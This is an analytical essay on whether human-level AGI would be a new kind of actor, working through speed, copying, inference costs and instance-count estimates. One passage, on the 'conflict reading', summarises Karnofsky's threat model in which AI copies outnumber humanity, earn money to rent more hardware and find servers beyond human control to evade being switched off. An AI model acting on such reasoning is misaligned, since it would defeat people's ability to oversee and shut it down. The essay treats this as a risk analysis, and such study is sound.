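# Whether human-level AGI would be a different kind of cognitive actor from humans and institutions

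## The claim, its history and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most of the intellectual work a person can do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess or recognising faces. Debate about AGI often focuses on superintelligence, meaning machines far cleverer than people. Some researchers assume much less and argue that an AI system no cleverer than an ordinary person would still outdo any person, and perhaps any organisation, simply because it is software. It could think fast, run as many copies at once, work without stopping and pass on what it learns by copying. If they are right, introducing human-level AGI would be very different from adding one more competent colleague.

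Speed is how much thinking a system does per hour, relative to a human. A lawyer with a large enough speed advantage would finish reading a contract while the other side was still on the first page. Scalability is the ability to add workers by adding computing power, as if a call centre could answer ten times as many calls as usual on the morning after a storm without recruiting anyone. Persistence is the ability to keep working, with memory and purpose intact, without rest, ageing or staff turnover. The nearest human case might be a bookkeeper who has kept the same accounts for forty years and still remembers the reason for every odd entry, though a bookkeeper needs rest. Transferability is the ability to pass on skill or experience by copying it instead of teaching it, as if every surgeon in the country could perform a new operation the day after one surgeon learned it.

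### Weights, instances and inference compute

A present-day AI model is essentially a very large collection of stored numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input (a question, a photograph, a half-finished program) into an output. Developers find good values for the weights through training, a long and expensive process of adjusting them until the outputs improve. The trained weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. To use the model, someone must load the file onto suitable chips and give the model a task. Each running copy is called an instance. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own task and its own context (the text and other material it is working from), so one can draft a letter while another looks for a bug. Inference compute is the computing power that running instances use, as distinct from the computing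 power used for training.

Training a model costs far more than running one copy of it. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. The difference matters because, once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run several hundred million copies, by Karnofsky's estimate.

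A developer can copy an AI system's memory as well as its weights. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) liken a program's code to DNA and its memory state to a lifetime's experience, and point out that a digital computer can duplicate both. Such a copy would start with whatever the original had learned while working.

### Google DeepMind's definitions and its list of digital advantages

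Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, an ASI must reliably do better than tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and ask it for the answer. A system that only matched human experts on every task would fall between the two definitions.

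Under the ASI definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a crowd of AGIs could in principle qualify as an ASI even if no member were cleverer than the median human. Genewein and colleagues list this as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. They treat its prospects as an open research question, because nobody yet knows which kinds of problem a group of AI systems handles much better than its individual members, or how soon the work of organising the group cancels out the gain.

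They also list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Most of the six fit under speed, scalability, persistence or transferability, although the list does not use these headings.

| Advantage | What it amounts to | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power buys faster step-by-step thinking, or more thinking in parallel | Speed, and scalability for the parallel part |
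| Working memory and memorisation | Far more material in view at once than a person can manage; recall of large parts of the internet | None exactly |
| Substrate independence | Moving to another computer, potentially while running | Persistence |
| Lossless replication | Exact copies of code and memory, with backup, pausing and resuming | Scalability, persistence and transferability |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Instances can store, replay and pool what they have gone through | Transferability |

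Memory is the row that fits least well with the assumption that the system is "no cleverer than a person", because a person who could hold a whole library in mind would strike most of us as cleverer, not just better equipped. Replication accounts for three properties, which is a reason to doubt that the four are independent.

According to Genewein and colleagues, all six grow with computing power. People gain from faster computers too, but AI systems gain more, so the gap widens. They caution, however, that processing speed may show diminishing returns. They also note that a record of somebody else's experience can be insufficient for learning how to make decisions, because the observer did not choose the actions and so cannot always tell what caused what. Analogue computation, which is closer to what brains do, could in principle use less energy. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument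 that it is partly an advantage for humans to communicate so slowly, because it forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine without this limit may never need to do so.

### From Vinge to Amodei

The question of whether faster thinking makes a different kind of thinker goes back at least to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He called this sort of advantage "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. If a dog's mind ran at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, he thought it doubtful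 that it would reach any human insight. The first thought experiment suggests that a human-equivalent mind gains an enormous amount from speed alone, but the second suggests that speed doesn't raise the limit on what a mind can understand.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, turned such speculation into a catalogue. The paper covers both AGI and "uploads", hypothetical human minds copied into software, and sorts their possible advantages into four categories:

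- Hardware advantages, such as faster serial processing (one step after another), more parallel processing and more memory. Even a 10% difference in speed gives the faster mind more than an extra month over a year.
- Self-improvement advantages, where a mind rewrites its own algorithms, designs new mental modules for new kinds of problem, or edits its motivation so that boredom and fatigue disappear.
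- Co-operative advantages: copying, co-operation without selfish defectors, clearer communication and the transfer of skills.
- Human handicaps, meaning the biases and social pressures that distort human reasoning and that a digital mind might lack.

Speed belongs to Sotala's hardware category, and scalability and transferability to the co-operative one. On copying, Sotala contrasts the two or three decades it takes to bring a child to productive work with a digital mind, which costs nothing to duplicate beyond the hardware to run it. Persistence falls under self-improvement, where Sotala borrows Carl Shulman's idea of copying an uploaded worker while it is rested and motivated, then replacing the worker with that copy when it tires. This requires only a backup, but much of the rest does require self-improvement. Sotala concedes that many of the advantages, including perfect co-operation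 and skill transfer, rely to some degree on minds being easy to understand and modify, and that the value of copying is limited by the hardware available to run the copies.

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose vocabulary most later writers use. He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three to baking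 a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is immediately good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. An assessment of human-level AGI as such has to leave out indirect reach, because it depends on AI improving AI. Such an AGI might be a speed superintelligence, a collective one, or both, without being a quality superintelligence.

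Bostrom also lists the advantages of digital minds, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. On hardware, he notes that biological neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor's clock rate is about ten million times higher, and that brains tire after a few hours. A computer may need many operations to do the work of one neuron, however, so the difference in component speed does not give the difference in thinking speed. On software, he describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share one goal and so avoid the quarrels of human groups. He imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases every hour, after which each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. He adds that this requires a standard format for memories, which not all machine minds would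 share.

In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy argued that an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. His argument doesn't establish this, because Bostrom's collective form has to outperform every current cognitive system by a wide margin, including companies, governments and academic fields. A large population of human-level copies might do that, but no definition guarantees it. Yampolskiy allows that an AI combining all human skills would on average outperform any one person but "perhaps not humanity as a whole".

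The most widely quoted recent picture comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. In that definition, the resources used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow responses from the physical world or other software might limit them. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The writer Dwarkesh Patel has sketched a fully automated firm with similar properties.

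Amodei's description of a "country of geniuses" includes speed, scalability and a good deal of transferability, but it does not describe human-level AI, because each instance is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Anyone who cites it as evidence for what *human-level* systems could do is therefore also assuming a higher quality of intelligence. Karnofsky's 2022 argument is clearer because it deliberately sets superintelligence aside and relies on numbers and resources. He argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to rival humanity in population, and could then earn money to rent more hardware and run still more copies.

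### Why "human-level" is a slippery label

In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) argues that because AI skills improve at different rates, many will be far beyond human level by the time the last one reaches it. For example, any "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better at arithmetic than any human. The first AI to be at least as good as a person at everything would therefore be far better at some things, even though the term "human-level" suggests an equal.

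By 2026, AI systems had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Genewein and colleagues mention both feats in a report that treats AGI as still to come. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, so they conclude that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks".

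The human side of the comparison is also hard to define. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, observes that people's ability at any given kind of mental work varies so much that no single human level exists. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further, arguing that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. That seems overstated, since a system that beat every person on every dimension anyone cared about would clearly be smarter. The difficulty is in judging systems that are better than people on some dimensions and worse on others, as actual AI systems are. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly dismisses the exact threshold of human parity as moot because human and machine cognition specialise in different things. Existing tests could not locate that threshold anyway, since according to *Measuring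 Progress Toward AGI* (2026) they neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor include robust comparisons with human performance.

Definitions of AGI have varied accordingly. *AGI*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces one to 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". Including speed makes part of the claim about AGI's advantages true by definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposes a series of levels, and Google DeepMind's median-human standard corresponds to the one called "Competent". METR itself uses the term for systems that can do expert-level work on complex projects lasting months. An argument that is sound for AGI as METR defines it may fail under DeepMind's standard, which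 many systems with only mediocre strategic ability would meet.

Grace also distinguishes a machine that can do what a human does at any cost from one that can do it for a human's wage. The first could arrive years before the second, but only the second could be scaled up freely, so scalability depends on price as much as on ability. The delay need not last long, however. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a billion-dollar job would cost about a quarter of a million dollars six years later.

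The "merely human-level" AGI is therefore something of an idealisation, which holds cleverness fixed to show what speed, copying and the other differences contribute. In real systems cleverness differs too, so when a thousand instances beat a human team, their win may be partly due to some skill at which each instance was already superhuman.

### Three things "qualitatively different" can mean

Writers who call AGI a different kind of actor tend to conflate three claims, though evidence for one often does not support another.

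On the capability reading, AGI could do things that no human or institution could do at any price. One can test a proposed ability by imagining an unlimited budget to hire, train and organise people, and asking whether they could produce the same result. The comparison has to include institutions, because a machine that outdoes one accountant has not necessarily outdone an accounting firm. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), counts nations and corporations as "human" agents, since people are their central parts. James Bach objected in 2010, as Sotala reports, that corporations, governments, churches and universities already are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would give organisations more power but not a new kind of power. Sotala replies that organisations can add parallel thinking but not serial speed, that they cannot copy or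 merge minds, and that they lose efficiency as they grow and suffer from internal factions. Inefficiency and factions are differences of degree, which a better-run organisation could narrow. Serial speed and copying are stronger candidates for a difference in kind, because no recruitment budget makes a person think a hundred times faster or puts one person's experience directly into another's head.

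The design reading, that AGI would be built differently and would behave differently, is the easiest of the three to defend. Operators could pause an AGI for a year, restore it from last week's backup, or shut down ten thousand specialist instances and restart them unchanged when demand returned. No one can do this with employees or departments. Genewein and colleagues expect such abilities to put AI systems under evolutionary pressures very different from those on humans. But a different design is not necessarily an advantage, as Lawrence's argument about bandwidth illustrates, and a system very unlike humans could still perform worse than a competent ministry.

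On the conflict reading, AGI would prevail if it and humanity were opposed, which is close to what the philosopher John Danaher calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis. Karnofsky defends a version of this thesis for human-level systems, and treats whether they would ever want such a fight as a separate question. His version does not depend on the capability reading, since an army can win by numbers even if none of its soldiers does anything new. The capability reading also does not imply that AGI would win, because a system might prove theorems that no university could prove while running on servers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky grants that the off switch would make it harder for the AI systems to win, but he expects a large enough population of them to find servers that nobody else controls.

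## Speed: what faster thinking gains and what it cannot shorten

Bostrom's ten-million-fold speed gap between neurons and microprocessors is a poor guide to how fast a model thinks, because each small step of the model's thinking takes millions of processor cycles. A language model writes text in fragments called tokens, one at a time, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and it can't start the next token until it has finished the current one.

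Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how long this takes. For a model that runs on one chip and has little text to keep track of, the answer is whichever takes longer, the reading or the arithmetic:

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is how many bytes the chip can read from memory per second, b is how many requests it serves at once, and C is how many arithmetic operations it can do per second. A faster processor clock raises C. But when few requests share the chip, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so a higher C does not make the model faster.

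The fastest service on standard Nvidia chips that Erdil cites ran Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, at about 150 tokens a second. That is roughly 7 milliseconds per token, during which a processor at Bostrom's clock rate would tick about 13 million times. The comparison also misleads about humans because the brain, as Sotala notes, is massively parallel, and billions of slow neurons working at once can produce a quick thought.

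Developers can gain some speed by splitting a model across several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips then have to exchange partial results many times per token, and the exchange takes longer as more chips are added. Erdil shows that past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower, however much a buyer is willing to pay. In a simplified version of the calculation, top speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting. Commercial offers are of the same order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a fast mode with up to twice the speed at twice the price, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at roughly 2.5 times standard speed.

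### How fast models write, and how long they take to finish

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's September 2026 model writes 37 tokens a second on its highest reasoning setting. The company also recorded 54, so these figures vary with the day and the load. Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens a second, and Artificial Analysis gives 69 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That is a range of roughly 1,700 to 3,100 words a minute, or 11 to 21 times the pace of ordinary speech. If speech is used as a rough measure of thought, current models are near the bottom of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed. Models read far faster than they write, because they can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

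How fast a model writes is a poor guide to how soon it gives a good answer, because models now write out long chains of reasoning first. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting reasons for 208 seconds before it starts answering, compared with a median of 15 seconds for similarly priced models. It takes about 19 minutes to finish an average task in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a set of tests of knowledge work, programming and science. On its lowest setting, it starts answering after about 3 seconds and finishes a task in about 4 minutes. A faster model can also lose its advantage by writing more. Fable 5.1 produces more tokens per second than Astra, but it used about 110 million tokens on the index, while Astra used 54 to 60 million.

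METR times human experts on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that work in a loop and use tools such as a command line or a web browser. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than the experts on tasks the agents complete. The agents write code faster, but METR attributes much of the difference to their taking fewer actions, because they often get a program right on the first try and have less to look up.

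*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares agents with people across a wider range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. They were about eight and a half times faster overall, but each action took them around three times as long. So a good part of their measured lead comes from taking fewer, larger steps, which a simple picture of a human mind running faster does not account for.

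Both comparisons leave out failures. According to METR, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Quick retries help with the mixed group, provided someone can tell which attempt worked, but not with the tasks the model always fails.

### Amdahl's law

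In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much a program gains from extra processors, and the same arithmetic applies to faster thinking. Suppose that a fraction f of a task's duration is serial, meaning here that faster thinking can't shorten it, and that the rest goes s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / ( f + (1 − f) / s )

If a 100-day project includes 30 days of waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten, then f = 0.3. A system that thinks 50 times faster than the original team would finish the other 70 days' work in 1.4 days. The project would then take 31.4 days, a speed-up of about 3.2. Infinitely fast thinking would cut it to 30 days, a speed-up of about 3.3.

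| Serial part f | s = 10 | s = 50 | s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 34 | 50 | 100 |

Let f be the share of a task's time that faster thinking cannot shorten. The dispute over whether AGI would run at 10 or 100 times human speed matters a great deal when f is 0.01 but hardly matters when f is 0.3, because at 0.3 thinking ten times faster already captures most of the available gain.

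"Serial" has a second meaning in computing that is easily confused with this one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems, such as predicting certain physical systems or making a long sequence of decisions, must be solved step by step, so adding processors can't speed them up. A faster thinker can still solve them sooner, because each step takes less time. As Sotala argued, an organisation can't gain serial speed by hiring, because a thousand analysts can't divide up a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before.

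### What the serial part consists of

Faster thinking cannot shorten the time an agent spends waiting for slow software. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, timed three open-source agents and found that tools, such as programs the agent runs, took 13% to 48% of the total time. At 48%, even an infinitely fast model would only about double the agent's speed. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports a smaller share for tools, with the model accounting for 71% to 98% of running time, so the tools' share depends heavily on the task and the set-up. A few very slow calls can also cause much of the delay. In a web-browsing test in *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

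The tools' share of the running time grows as models get faster. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that moving one agent to a machine with a better graphics chip cut the model's share from 88% to 77%. If the tools took as long as before, the model ran 2.2 times faster and the whole agent 1.9 times faster. Still, tool time is probably the easiest part of f to reduce, since human or AI programmers can rewrite slow software.

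Other people are harder to speed up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range (by human time) needed at least one human intervention, and an agent may have to wait for the human to reply. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small industry trial, developers who used an agent took at least as long on every first-day task as colleagues working without AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models AI-assisted work with Amdahl's law, treating human judgement about unfamiliar problems as the serial part. An AGI would by definition supply most of that judgement itself, so today's delays overstate this part of the serial fraction f for an AGI. It would still have to wait for customers, regulators and anyone else whose agreement it needed.

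The physical world also limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, that no technology can speed up. If AI makes only the mental work 100 times faster, the project still takes 12.2 months, a speed-up of about 3. If robots also make the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of 10. Waiting for biological processes then takes up 83% of the project, compared with 8% originally.

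Even the threefold figure looks too high. Hebenstreit and colleagues classify ethics approval and publication as mental work, so their calculation also speeds up committees and journals a hundredfold. Yet ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and one study they cite found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Most of that time is spent in queues, which an applicant cannot shorten by thinking faster. If six of the 24 months were queues of this kind, the project would take about 18 months and the speed-up would be twofold. Institutions could abolish many of these queues, for instance by letting AI systems do the reviewing, but they would have to choose to do so.

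The time needed to manufacture chips also weakens a well-known argument for runaway speed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a "speed explosion" in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' subjective time. If the designers are AI systems running on the new chips, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on towards zero. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would eventually stop this, but manufacturing would stop it much earlier, as Sotala also suggests. If each generation of chips took six months to build and install, no doubling could take less than six months, however quickly the designers worked.

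Some fields have almost none of this waiting. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that in pure mathematics and algorithm design, a computer can hold the problem, the proposed solution and the decisive check. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. When a proof came with a version that a computer can check, nobody had to wait for a referee to learn whether it was correct. Software development also involves little waiting, apart from slow test runs and the time users take to react. Machine learning research involves more than it appears to, because its experiments consist of training models, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

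### Can better thinking replace experiments?

A faster thinker might be able to shrink f, which Amdahl's law takes as given. During a week-long experiment, a system that thinks 50 times faster than a person has the equivalent of nearly a year to plan for every likely result. It can simulate many candidates and test only the promising ones, or drop a line of work as soon as the first result looks bad. If better planning halved the waiting in the 100-day project above from 30 days to 15, the project would take 16.4 days. This is a speed-up of about 6, nearly twice what infinitely fast thinking could achieve with the original experiments.

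This is a good reply, and some evidence supports it. DeBardeleben describes a plausible search for a new material in which AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulations cut these to forty, and the laboratory makes only six. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. The project's researchers estimated that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately didn't model simulations replacing biological experiments, so their tenfold figure doesn't count against the reply.

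But simulations depend on earlier measurements, and researchers can trust them only in conditions where someone has checked them against reality. DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents would make selection and validation easy too, and answers that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". Two theories that fit all existing data equally well will keep doing so until someone collects more.

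It is also unclear how much an experiment improves when a merely human-level mind thinks about it for longer. DeBardeleben reports a study by Pal and colleagues of a system that generated hypotheses over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between them. When Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about a hundredfold acceleration of mental work, seven thought it too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought it too high for that as well. The reply relies on these same two tasks. The researchers may well have underestimated AI, but speed alone would not prove them wrong if the system's judgement were only as good as theirs.

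The reply therefore works best where good simulations exist and most experiments fail for foreseeable reasons, as in much screening of materials and drug candidates. It is much weaker where the delay is part of what researchers want to measure. A trial of whether a drug prevents relapse over five years has to follow patients for five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts relapse, and validating that sign takes trials of its own.

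## Scalability: how many copies could run at once

Developers train a model on trillions of tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one instance would need more than 12,000 years to write 20 trillion. Each token also takes about three times as many operations in training as in ordinary use, because training includes computing how to adjust the weights. Training takes months instead of millennia only because tens of thousands of chips share the work. Once training ends, those chips can run copies of the finished model.

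The number of instances that the training budget would cover for a year is

instances = T / ( r × 31.5 million )

Here T is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, r is the number of operations per second that one instance needs, and 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. Suppose T is 10^27 and r is 10^14. One instance then uses about 3.15 × 10^21 operations in a year, so 10^27 operations would run about 320,000 instances for a year. The one-year period is arbitrary. If the training run took 100 days, the same chips can do 10^27 operations every 100 days, which is enough to run nearly 1.2 million instances at once for as long as the chips have power.

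The value of r depends heavily on how much a model reasons before it answers. If every task needs a hundred times as much reasoning and the instances must still finish tasks at the same pace, r rises to 10^16 and the budget supports only about 3,200 instances. The developer could instead keep all 320,000 and let each take a hundred times as long on each task. Either way, the chips complete a hundredth as many tasks in the same time.

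### Karnofsky's estimate and more recent ones

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post applies the same formula to a much larger training run. Karnofsky imagines a human-level system, arriving around 2036, that took 10^30 operations to train and needs 10^14 operations per second to run. That gives about 300 million instances for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Both figures come from the ranges in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power such a system would need. The report's central estimate for running the system is ten times higher, which on its own would cut the count to about 30 million. But Karnofsky notes that using all the central estimates together would raise the count, because they imply an even larger training run.

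*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, starts instead from the chips OpenAI was already using to run its models. They had the capacity of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and Epoch AI estimates they could do 10^25 useful operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion, and combining the two gives a median estimate of 19 trillion.

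Converting tokens into a number of workers is harder. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day of thought comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's output matches that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the output matches the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI estimates 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The same chips would support about 1.2 million workers at Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second for each worker, or about 100,000 at 10^15, Epoch AI's figure for the brain.

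Estimates of how many AI workers could run at once depend as much on the definition of a worker as on the number of chips. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates that the whole world's computing power could support only 6.8 million. It assumes that each worker writes 57.6 million tokens a month, about twelve times Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

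In a newer estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model.

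These totals are for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's working stock at roughly 12 to 16 million. OpenAI's share is therefore 11–15%, and the same share of the 2027 hardware would run roughly 4 to 25 million frontier agents. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million is more than all the world's chips could run on frontier models by then, let alone one developer's.

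A few million workers would still be a very large organisation. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the frontier AI laboratories together employ perhaps 10,000 people. But the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, and current agents can do only some of its work.

### The objection from inference costs

All these counts could be far too high for the first human-level systems. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers were getting less from larger training runs and more from letting models reason for longer. OpenAI had already shown a model, o3, using 10,000 times as much computing power on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model. A developer trains a model once but needs computing power for reasoning on every task. If human-level ability came from a hundredfold increase in reasoning,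 the developer could run the new system on only 1% as many tasks at first.

The effect on price could be just as large. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 does an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might charge $50 to $100. If a human-level successor needed a hundred times as many tokens at the same price, the same work would cost $100 to $1,000, and most employers would keep the engineer. This would also stall the growth in copies that Karnofsky expects, because their earnings wouldn't cover the cost of running more.

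But not every task needs deep reasoning. Ord notes that a user can use a thousand times the normal amount of compute on a hard mathematical problem and nothing extra on an easy one. If a tenth of all tasks needed a hundred times as much reasoning and the rest needed no more than before, the average compute per task would rise about elevenfold. The 320,000 instances in the first example would then fall to about 29,000 rather than 3,200.

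Developers may also be able to move the computation used for reasoning back into training. Ord describes how Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program began with a neural network that suggested moves without searching ahead. Before each move in practice games, it used the network to search through many possible continuations, which produced better moves but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest those better moves without the search, and repeated the process. Each new network played better without search than the previous one had, though not quite as well as the previous one with search. An AGI developer could likewise use a lot of computation for reasoning during training, then run copies that need less computation but have absorbed much of the benefit. This should work best in fields such as mathematics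 and programming, where a computer can check which answers are right.

Running costs are also falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed workload falls about fourfold a year, as hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper and algorithms get about three times more efficient. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would be offset in about three years and four months. Prices have fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023, which would offset a hundredfold increase in under two years. But price cuts are a less reliable guide to the number of copies that could run, because some come from competition between sellers and not from doing more with each chip.

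The number of chips is also growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on hardware is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together with the fall in costs, this could increase the number of instances of fixed ability about tenfold a year. At that rate, even the 3,200 instances would become 320,000 again after two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a faster fall in costs and get 25-fold growth a year.

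This reply is weak because it assumes a fixed workload. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, and that much useful work may require those systems. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI also helps attackers, so a defender may have to keep buying the most expensive model. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord still held that the cost of extra reasoning was exploding, and he expected progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

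The objection is therefore strongest for the first few years. If costs fell fourfold each year, a 10,000-fold increase would take between six and seven years to disappear, and human-level AI would remain scarce during that time. Ord sees a benefit in this delay, because researchers could study the systems and world leaders could see them at work before the systems transformed society.

### Speed, numbers and depth of reasoning

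A developer can use the same chips to run more instances, to run each one faster or to let each one reason for longer. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second. The table shows some ways to divide them up, assuming that running faster takes no extra compute per token.

| Tokens per second, each instance | Tokens of reasoning per task | Instances at once | Time per task | Tasks per day |
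|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 4.4 million | 33 minutes | 190 million |
| 500 | 100,000 | 440,000 | 3.3 minutes | 190 million |
| 50 | 1 million | 4.4 million | 5.6 hours | 19 million |
| 500 | 1 million | 440,000 | 33 minutes | 19 million |

Faster instances finish each task sooner, but there are fewer of them, so the number of tasks per day stays the same. Deeper reasoning on each task reduces that number. Amodei describes "millions of instances" running at 10 to 100 times human speed. If human speed means the speed of ordinary speech, these chips could run about 6.6 million instances at ten times human speed, but only about 660,000 at a hundred times. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* pairs the number of copies with a specific speed, projecting about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of a leading developer's computing power.

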